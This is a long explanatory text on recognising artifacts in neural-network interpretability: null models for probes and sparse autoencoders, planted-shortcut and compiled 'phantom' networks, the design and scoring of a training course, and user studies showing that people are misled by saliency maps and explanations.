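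If a probe does no better than the null, it has not shown that training put the information there, though the information may still be present. What the test measures depends on the null model. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the embeddings tests what the layers added. The paper's claim that full randomisation leaves no dead-salmon artifacts is too strong, because the test only limits how often they occur. Someone who tests each of BERT's 12 layers at the 5 per cent level would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent.

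Null models need not take much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several that require no retraining, such as randomising a single block or rotating the internal activity at random.

### Readable features in random networks

**Sparse autoencoders** have the same problem. These small networks rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it accordingly, for example "legal terms". Readable labels make it seem that the method has found the concepts the larger network uses.

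In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to pick out the words that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The descriptions were near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

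Unlike the features in trained networks, most features in random networks responded to only one word or a few, and they became no more complex in later layers. A label such as "the word Tuesday" can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract a feature is, as well as how readable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reported high scores for a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different starting point. Repeating the analysis is therefore another useful check.

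Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The comparison slightly favours the randomised autoencoders, because one of the three variants could still adjust its features within a limit. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four ordinary autoencoder designs reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. An autoencoder can therefore score well on these measures and still produce a poor list of features.

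Random networks don't always produce features that look meaningful. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the dimensions of three language models, without an autoencoder. An automatic search of random copies, with 200 attempts per model, found no features for two of the models and one for the third, which made no sense. Comparing a trained model with random copies can therefore separate learned features from artifacts if the measure is strict enough.

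### Intervening on a component

Passing a null test still leaves a gap between "this feature is active when the concept appears" and "the model uses this feature for the concept". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured that gap in Pythia models. Its test accepted a feature if a certain word followed the feature's activation more than four times as often as usual. All 16 artificial null features failed this test. The researchers then took the most strongly associated real features, subtracted each one from the model's internal activity, and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular:

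$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

$\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error for the word, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature counted as supported if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and the error for the word had risen.

This was true of 45 per cent of the features and 0.5 per cent of equally active control features. The association was therefore useful evidence, but more than half of the features that passed had no support from the intervention. Some may have failed because the effect was too small to detect or because other features compensated.

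Replacing activity with activity from another input is often more informative than removing it. Suppose an attention picture suggests that one head carries information about whether the subject is plural. The reader runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", then inserts the head's activity from the second sentence into the first. If the suggestion is right, the model's prediction should shift from "are" towards "is". Deleting the head might change the output in many ways, but this shift is hard to explain unless the head carries the number of the subject. As a control, the reader can repeat the test with a different head, or with two sentences that differ only in the last word.

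If the prediction fails, the picture was probably misleading, or another component has taken over the head's role. If it succeeds, the head can influence the choice of verb, but it may not be the only influence, and several explanations may fit the same model equally well.

### What several passes are worth

Suppose a reader thinks a suspicious pattern is as likely to be a real finding as an artifact. Real findings pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and artifacts pass it 30 per cent of the time. After one pass, the probability that the finding is real is

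$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

If the pattern also passes a second, independent test with the same rates, the probability that it is real rises to 90 per cent, because real findings pass both tests 81 per cent of the time and artifacts only 9 per cent. If the pattern fails the first test, the probability drops to 12.5 per cent.

The second pass is much weaker evidence if both tests have the same weakness. Suppose artifacts that passed the first test have an 80 per cent chance of passing the second, instead of 30. Artifacts then pass both 24 per cent of the time, and the probability after two passes is only 77 per cent. The tests with random weights and shuffled labels may share a weakness, since a noisy map can pass both. It is better to combine random weights with blurred patches, because a noisy map should do badly when the reader blurs the patches it marks, and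 an edge tracing that does well on the blurring test should fail with random weights.

The probability that a pattern is real also depends on how common real ones are. If only one in five such patterns is real, passing one test raises the probability to 43 per cent, and passing two independent tests raises it to 69 per cent. All the rates here are invented for illustration. Measuring them would require a collection of pictures for which someone already knows the right reading.

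## Building a course from cases with known answers

A trainer needs pictures whose correct reading is known, both to teach people to recognise artifacts and to test whether they have learned. Radiology departments get some of these pictures by scanning **phantoms**, test objects of known structure that staff use to check imaging devices. If a phantom contains one rod and the image shows two, the second rod is an artifact. A phantom is easier to obtain than a patient, gives more consistent results, and puts nobody at risk.

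A phantom only has to resemble the body in the properties that the scanner responds to. An X-ray phantom must absorb X-rays as tissue does, but needn't have the texture of tissue. An ultrasound phantom must scatter sound as tissue does, but its X-ray absorption doesn't matter. A good phantom for one scanner can therefore be useless for another, and the same limit applies to neural networks used as phantoms.

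### Networks that serve as phantoms

The simplest case with a known answer is a classifier with a planted shortcut. The trainer adds a cue to the training images of one class and trains a network on them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their cues were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

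A synthetic image set lets the trainer control the whole picture. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background alone could not predict the class. The networks still classified about 99 per cent of test images correctly, so they must have used the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues also treat any importance a map gives the background as an error, but that is less certain. A network can use an uninformative background to remove noise, as a suppressor variable does. It also has to use the inside of an empty circle, which is background, to tell it from a filled one.

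Known answers can also expose a bad measure of map quality. One common measure keeps only the marked parts of a picture and records how far the network's confidence falls. A map that marks everything gets the best score. Of the measures Domeniconi and colleagues compared, this one agreed least with the known answers. A trainer who used it for feedback would reward the wrong maps.

Compiled transformers have a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The model first assigns 1 to every x and 0 to every other letter, and then an attention head averages these numbers. For the text "xacx", leaving aside the marker that opens the text, the last position gives each letter a weight of ¼ and gets (1 + 0 + 0 +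 1)/4 = ½. The attention picture shows four equal weights, but not that the head counts x's, because that information is in the values. The model also contains an attention layer that does nothing, since the architecture has to begin with one. A trainer could show learners a picture of this layer and see whether they invent a function for it.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and internal activity in compiled models are zero, which makes them look unlike trained models. They instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs. During training, they swapped internal activity between two inputs, in the program and in the matching part of the network, and penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's. They also swapped activity in parts that should have no function, and penalised any change in the output.

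| Model | Known in advance | What it can certify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a planted shortcut | Where the cue is and which images have it | Whether a map marks a cue that the network uses, once an intervention has confirmed the use | What else the network uses |
| Synthetic image set | Which parts predict the class | Whether a map marks the informative object | Which pixels of the object matter, and whether the background acts as a suppressor |
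| Compiled transformer | Every step of the computation | Whether a reader has described the mechanism correctly | Whether the reader could do the same with a trained model |

Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A reader who misinterprets a four-layer model that counts letters is not ready to interpret a large language model, but interpreting the small model correctly is little evidence that the reader can interpret a large one.

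### Planted cues that the network ignores

A planted cue gives the network a chance to take a shortcut, but the network may not take it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the cue with an intervention:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x+\text{cue})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the network predicts for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding a hospital tag to 100 X-rays that the network had put in other classes changes its prediction to $j$ for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a network as relying on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

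Saliency maps could not have replaced this test. The researchers compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the similarity for the dog photographs, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
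| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the tag stood out slightly more in the network that did not rely on it. The gap was wider for X-rays of hands (0.67 against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients), but even there the maps of normal networks partly matched the ideal. A trainer who relied on the map for the answer would teach learners that a bright tag means a shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the paper's generally pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect cues the user doesn't know about, though that would not make a single bright tag safer to interpret.

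Known mechanisms also need checking. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that should compute $3x+2$ in one component while two others stay idle. Under an earlier training method, such a network could reach perfect accuracy even though the supposedly idle components still affected its output. Lindner and colleagues found a similar problem when they compressed a compiled model that sorts numbers. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It encoded each number's target position differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

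### A marker in pneumonia X-rays

*When Explanations Lie* is a 2026 tutorial for new master's and doctoral students, written for the Educational Challenge at MICCAI, a medical image computing conference. Students train a small network to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs in children's chest X-rays that are 64 pixels wide. They code five saliency-map methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls.

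In the run the tutorial reports, the network classified 87.5 per cent of 624 test images correctly. It correctly identified 98.7 per cent of the pneumonia cases but only 68.8 per cent of the healthy children. The tutorial then applies randomisation tests to the plain gradient. The gradient map's correlation with the original map was 0.34 when the final classifier was randomised, 0.09 when the feature layers were randomised, and 0.04 when the entire network was random. The correlation was 0.03 for a network trained on shuffled labels, but that network had reached only about 54 per cent accuracy on its training images. The tutorial acknowledges that this test was weaker than the original version because the network had not memorised the labels. Students don't see how the other four methods perform on these tests.

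For the planted shortcut, each pneumonia image gets a bright square, 8 pixels wide, in the top left corner, and each healthy image gets one in the bottom right. A network trained on these images got 100 per cent of test images right with the squares and 67.1 per cent without them. The first network's results imply that about 62.5 per cent of the test images show pneumonia, so always answering "pneumonia" would have done nearly as well on the unmarked images. When the notebook replaced the corners of one pneumonia image with grey, the network's probability of pneumonia fell from 1.0 to 0.40.

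The tutorial also measures how much of each map lies inside the marker. It then calculates a deletion score (lower is better), which here is the average probability of pneumonia as the notebook removes pixels, starting with the most salient.

| Method | Share of the map inside the marker | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.89 |
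| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The marker covers 1.6 per cent of the picture, so Grad-CAM gave it hardly more than an evenly spread map would have. The plain gradient gave it about 17 times as much as an even map would, although its result looks poor in the table. Occlusion had an advantage because its patches were the same size as the marker and one of them covered it completely. Its result might have been less perfect with a marker of a different size or position.

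These shares and scores come from one image in one run, so they can't rank the methods. Grad-CAM did worst at marking the square but second best on deletion. The tutorial describes Grad-CAM's deletion score as relatively high, which could lead a student to think that the two measures agree. The experiment still works as a lesson because the accuracy gap establishes the shortcut without any map, and students can then see which maps reveal it.

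### A peak on an empty corner

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained two networks on photographs of cats and cars. The original network trained on 300 small photographs of each. The shortcut network trained on the same photographs, except that every car photograph had a white square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner. Birchfield then recorded how often the brightest point of each map fell inside that corner.

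| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Original | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The accuracy figures show that the second network used the marker. The last row is surprising because a clean image has nothing special in its corner. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy method when the cue is absent from the image.

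This conclusion depends on what the peak means. If every car picture in training had a marker in the corner, an empty corner is evidence for "cat". A network that has learned this would use the corner of every picture, so a peak there would be faithful and a reader would be wrong to dismiss it as an artifact.

The other possibility is a padding artifact. The network pools its last feature map over all positions, so it does not directly record where a response occurred. It can tell a corner from the middle mainly by border effects, such as the change from the picture to the zero padding around it. A filter that learned to detect a white square against that border may respond weakly to any bright background there. In that case the network does have a shortcut, but the peak on a clean image is a by-product of it and may have little influence on the answer.

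The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations. A peak is just the highest point of a map, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. Grad-CAM also has an easier target, because each cell of its coarse map covers several pixels, while noise can easily move the peak of a gradient map. The corner peak probably comes from training on the marker, given the 0 per cent on marked images, but this isn't certain without a figure for the original network on clean images.

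Birchfield did not edit the corner of the clean images, though doing so would have helped. Adding a margin around the picture would show whether the peak moves to the new corner, as a padding artifact should. Changing the old corner, and another corner for comparison, would show how much the class score depends on the old one.

Other experiments give no general support for relying on Grad-CAM to reveal a cue that is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep, which Bacha and George regard as unavoidable because the cue is not in the picture. They found the cue by tracing the mistake back to the training images that had influenced it most,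 which were sheep with the red square. Birchfield's result shows that a map of a clean image can sometimes point to the cue's usual place. A learner who had seen only that example would expect this every time, while one who had seen only the pneumonia tutorial might conclude that Grad-CAM misses corner markers even when they are present.

### A course with matched cases

Neither Birchfield nor the MICCAI tutorial reports testing learners. Both provide exercises, but students know from the start that a marker is present and where it is. A course that aims to teach recognition has to hide the answer until learners have given their own.

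It could begin with catalogue entries that include the cause of each artifact. Learners would then practise on mixed cases, with feedback after each. The most useful cases come in pairs that look alike but have different answers, such as these:

| Picture | Misleading case | Real finding | How the trainer establishes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright band at the border | Network with zero padding and no marker in training | Network that relies on a marker there | Add a margin; paste the marker onto other images |
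| Blank area over a dark lesion | Black baseline, and a network that relies on the lesion | Network that ignores the lesion | Replace the lesion with healthy skin and measure the output |
| Clear outline of an animal | Guided backpropagation on a network that relies on a corner patch | Network that relies on the animal's shape | Remove the animal and keep the patch, then do the reverse |
| Stripe at the first word | Attention sink | Head that responds to that word | Put a neutral sentence in front |

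Without the real findings, learners could score well by always answering "artifact", as they could in the Medina survey. The pairs also keep learners from relying on a picture's appearance when it doesn't contain the answer. Practice can't teach people to see a difference that isn't there, as with the watermarks on cats and dogs, so the course needs a third answer, "this needs a test". A learner who chooses it would pick a test, predict the result and then see what happened. Feedback should also show the intervention, for instance the class score with and without the marker, and not just the word "correct".

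Learners should also see many maps from the same network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that papers typically show only a few example maps, too few for a reader to tell whether a map is informative or favours the same place in every picture. A learner who sees a peak in the top left corner of one map may take it for a discovery, but the same peak across fifty images suggests that the network or the method favours that corner.

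The final test should give no feedback and should introduce images, networks and attribution methods that learners did not see in practice, preferably changing one thing at a time. The first block could use new images with familiar networks, the second new networks, and the third new attribution methods. If scores hold up in the first two blocks but drop sharply in the third, the learners have learned what artifacts look like only in the methods they practised on, and the course should not certify them for others.

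To find out whether the course caused any improvement, the trainer should randomly assign people to take it or not, and give both groups the same tests before the course, immediately after it and some months later. Each test needs new cases of similar difficulty, so that nobody can benefit from remembering pictures. The delayed test matters because most of the studies of training in medical imaging tested people only at the end of training.

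The tests also need enough cases. If a reader recognises 85 per cent of artifacts in the long run, the result on 40 artifact cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{40}}\approx 0.056$$

so the measured rate could easily lie anywhere between about 74 and 96 per cent. Forty cases can show that a group has improved, but they can't reliably separate a good reader from a mediocre one.

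### Scoring errors and confidence

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a reader makes. A miss occurs when the reader accepts an artifact as a real finding, and a false alarm when the reader dismisses a real finding as an artifact. If half the cases are artifacts, a reader who gets 95 per cent of the artifacts and 65 per cent of the real findings right has an accuracy of 80 per cent, and so does a reader with the reverse pattern. The first reader makes more false alarms and will overlook real shortcuts, while the second makes more misses and will draw conclusions about the network from artifacts. Which error is worse depends on the job. Someone who approves medical software should probably worry more about false alarms, since they can leave a faulty network in use. The trainer should count requests for a test separately, because a reader who requests one for every case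 avoids errors but doesn't save any work.

Readers should also state, for each answer, how likely they think it is to be right. The Brier score combines these statements with the results:

$$B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose a reader claims to be 90 per cent sure of 20 answers and gets 14 right. The 14 correct answers contribute 0.01 each and the six wrong ones 0.81 each, so the average is 0.25. Someone who said "50 per cent" every time would also score 0.25. If the same reader had claimed 70 per cent, the score would have been 0.21. Overconfidence has thus cancelled the whole benefit of being right more often than not, and a course that raised confidence faster than accuracy could do harm while its pass rate improved.

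### How the share of artifacts changes the result

A test with equal numbers of artifacts and real findings is efficient, but its results don't apply directly to settings with a different mix. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 85 per cent of each kind and examines 2,000 suspicious patterns.

| Share that are artifacts | Artifacts called "artifact" | Real findings called "artifact" | Share of "artifact" calls that are right |
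|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 85% |
| 5% | 85 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 23% |

When artifacts are rare, most of the patterns a reader calls artifacts are real findings, because there are many more real findings to misjudge. The reader is no worse than before, but anyone who acts on these calls will discard more than three real findings for every artifact. For 85 per cent of "artifact" calls to be right when 5 per cent of the patterns are artifacts, the reader would have to misjudge fewer than one real finding in a hundred. The problem reverses when artifacts are common. If 95 per cent of the patterns are artifacts, only 23 per cent of the reader's "real" calls are right.

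Nobody appears to know how common artifacts are among the maps people interpret in their work, and the rate surely varies with the method and the network. A trainer can estimate the local rate by running interventions on a random sample of pictures from the learners' own work. One block of the test should then include artifacts at that rate, and learners should know the rate, because they should respond differently to the same suspicious band when artifacts are rare.

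### Learning the look of planted cases

The main risk of such a course is that people learn to recognise planted cases but fail on natural ones. Planted markers are usually small, bright, sharp-edged and in a fixed position. After seeing a hundred of them, a learner may just look for a bright square in a corner. A natural shortcut can affect the whole image, as a hospital's contrast setting does on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that maps that marked the tag and the stripes did not reliably reveal the blurred background. Evidence that an image is AI-generated can also be spread over its texture rather than concentrated in an object, according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection*.

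Bright markers also make the maps look more reliable than they are. Clark and colleagues warn that attribution methods may have succeeded in earlier work only because the informative feature also happened to stand out. Most planted markers are designed to be both informative and easy to see. A learner who sees the map highlight the marker, and is told that the network used it, comes to trust the map, although it might have highlighted the marker anyway. To prevent this, the trainer can put the same bright marker on both classes, so that it stands out but has no effect on the network's output. The trainer can also use a slight blur or change in contrast as a cue that affects the output without standing out. In each case, an intervention needs to confirm whether the cue affects the output.

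The course also needs some natural cases, such as the chest X-ray networks that did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. The answers to these cases are less certain because nobody planted the cue, so nobody can mark exactly where it is. Trainers can ask only about what the intervention established, such as whether the network needs the lungs, and leave out cases where different interventions give conflicting results.

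Gupta and colleagues also had to test how realistic their artificial transformers were. They applied a method for finding a network's active components to artificial and ordinary networks that performed the same task, and checked whether the results followed the same pattern. In all 11 tasks they compared, their trained models resembled ordinary ones more closely than compiled models did. A trainer can run a similar check by comparing each learner's scores on planted and natural cases. If learners who do well on one also do well on the other, the cheaper planted cases can stand in for most of the test. If the two scores are unrelated, passing on planted cases shows only that the learner can read planted cases.

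## What readers do with misleading explanations, and whether warnings help

A course on artifacts is worthwhile only if untrained readers make mistakes and teaching can correct them. There is good evidence that readers make mistakes, as data scientists, clinicians and students have all trusted explanations of AI models when they should have been suspicious. The evidence that teaching corrects these mistakes is weaker and comes mostly from other kinds of picture.

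### Data scientists who had a tutorial

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in US census records and trained models on them to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age. Eleven employees of a large technology company, who all worked with machine learning models, then examined a model with one of two tools. One tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input features, much as a saliency map divides it among pixels. The other displays a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can look at the curves directly.

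Each participant had a printed tutorial and answered questions that led towards the faults. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age 38, although Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

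Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and tools. About half, chosen at random, saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model highly for readiness.

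Survey participants also had to say what the axes of the graphs meant. In explanations of single predictions, 5.6 per cent of participants described the score axis accurately and 54.6 per cent did not understand it at all. Only 1.9 per cent described it accurately in each of the other two kinds of graph. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the correct label.

Every participant had access to a tutorial, so the survey can't show whether it helped, and some people may not have read it. But the result shows that providing an explanation of the scores is not enough for most people to understand them, even when they work in the field.

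### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased AI model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Each clinician was asked to assess two patients without help and six with advice from a model, which was systematically biased for three of the six. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

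Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table adds the reported changes to this figure.

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

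The maps marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had a real warning and did not act on it, which is a different mistake from taking an artifact for the model's mechanism. A course that taught them only that heat maps contain artifacts could make this worse, because a bright patch on bone looks like an error in the heat-map method.

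Nearly 67 per cent of the clinicians also did not know that a model could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reported, so they lacked the background to understand the warning. The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more training with such explanations, or that text might work better than pictures.

### Text and pictures compared

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, for each of which an AI model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a short written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Three radiologists had rated how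 much of each explanation was medically correct.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but text alone had opposite effects in two kinds of case. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, the text group was the most accurate, 6.6 points above the map group. Participants with text agreed with the AI more often (in 67.3 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent for the other types of explanation), which improves accuracy when the AI is right but reduces it when the AI is wrong.

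Saliency maps affected people differently. When the quality of the map did not match that of the advice, as when a medically sensible map accompanied a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than without an explanation. Participants evidently used the map's medical plausibility to judge whether the advice was right. The radiologists had rated the maps for medical correctness, not faithfulness to the network's computation, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a map that misrepresents that computation.

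The participants had little confidence in the maps. On average, they thought the model with saliency maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Sensible-looking maps still misled them, so a general warning about saliency maps may not be enough.

Combining text and maps worked best when the explanations matched the advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than without an explanation and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. But participants took 43.1 seconds per X-ray, compared with 36.0 without an explanation.

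Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, found the same effect of text on trust with a much simpler fault. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in writing. For half of the items, they removed the colour from the picture before giving it to the system, choosing pictures for which this made the answer wrong. Their 160 online participants saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations.

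Some explanations mentioned colours that the system could not have detected. One system, for example, labelled a summer scene as autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Such explanations could have exposed the fault, but participants who saw explanations rated the systems higher for recognising colours. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for the altered pictures were between 1.69 and 1.84 without explanations and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them. Ratings for recognising shapes and materials also rose. The explanations made people more favourable towards the systems in general but did little to help them identify the missing ability.

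### Tidier maps and higher ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how networks were trained so that their gradient maps would look less noisy. One network had ordinary training. A second had adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to fool the network, and a third had adversarial training plus an extra layer that smoothed its internal feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps, made from 20 pictures of clothing, animals and other objects. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

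| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothing pictures | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The last two rows, which come from separate tests of the networks, show that the networks whose classifications students trusted more made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. The students had no way of knowing this, and the adversarially trained networks resisted deliberate attacks far better. Still, the ratings can't have been a good guide to accuracy. A measure of the gradient maps' faithfulness also changed little between ordinary training and adversarial training with smoothing, from 0.22 to 0.23 for clothing and from 0.20 to 0.24 for photographs.

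In a direct comparison, 58 per cent of the students found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand. One student praised such maps because the highlighted area "better matches the object". That comment is about how plausible the map looks, and a student could say the same about the output of an edge filter. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether the maps helped anyone detect a mistake. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's preferences among explanations did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's behaviour.

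Studies that measure performance find smaller benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple situations but were of little use in complex ones. Teaching people to read a map more carefully won't give them useful information about a complex model if the map contains little of it.

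### Teaching the reader or changing the explanation

None of these researchers taught people to recognise artifacts in saliency maps or attention pictures, and we don't know whether anyone has run a controlled trial of such teaching. The MRI app trial suggests that artifact teaching can work for scanner images, but its participants operated the scanners professionally. The tutorials in Kaur's survey are closer in subject, but they explained what the scores meant and did not let people practise on misleading examples and get feedback.

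A course would also have to address the conclusions that readers draw beyond what an explanation shows. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested with 200 online participants whether people know what an explanation tells them and what it leaves out. They conclude that an easily understood explanation may convince people that it is true while also leading them to misinterpret it. Simplifying a saliency map may therefore not stop readers from going from "this region affects the output" to "this is how the model decides". In Kaur's survey, participants read the GAM graphs more accurately than the SHAP graphs, but they were just as willing to deploy the faulty model.

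Some researchers prefer to change the explanation. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for the limits of the other. Kayser's results for text combined with maps offer some support, though the combination also tended to lower accuracy when the explanations did not match the advice. The systematic review describes another option, counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to change to get a different answer. In an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, these explanations produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two attribution methods, one of them LRP.

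A better explanation reaches every reader, including those who would never take a course. But the designer has to know in advance which misunderstanding to prevent, and people will still see ordinary saliency maps in published papers. For these readers, the easiest remedy would be a written warning beside the map.

### Warnings about misleading graphs

Research on misleading graphs gives some idea of what a warning can achieve. A common trick is to start the vertical axis of a bar graph above zero. If two bars represent 50 and 55, the second should be 10 per cent taller, but it is twice as tall if the axis starts at 45. A careful viewer can still discover the exaggeration, because the numbers on the axis are correct.

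*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports that truncated axes misled doctoral students from both quantitative fields and the humanities. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant when there was no warning about truncated axes. The warning probably gave the humanities students some of the caution that the quantitative students had already learned. If so, warnings reduce the error but do not remove it, and even people who know about truncation are still misled. Marking the cut in the axis with a visual cue does not remove the error either.

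The quantitative students' small advantage suggests that general experience with graphs gives limited protection against truncated axes. This is weak evidence about the effect of practice, because the students chose their fields and may have differed before they started. It also does not show whether practice with truncated axes would help with other tricks, such as 3D effects. Similarly, learners on a saliency map course who practise on grids and padding frames may not recognise an attention sink when they later meet one.

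Correcting a mistake afterwards may work better than warning people beforehand. Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022) describes research by Winnifred Wijnker and colleagues, who found that people misled by a graph don't necessarily stay misled. Wijnker says that people often don't take the time to look at a graph properly. For a saliency map, the equivalent correction would be feedback that includes the result of an intervention.

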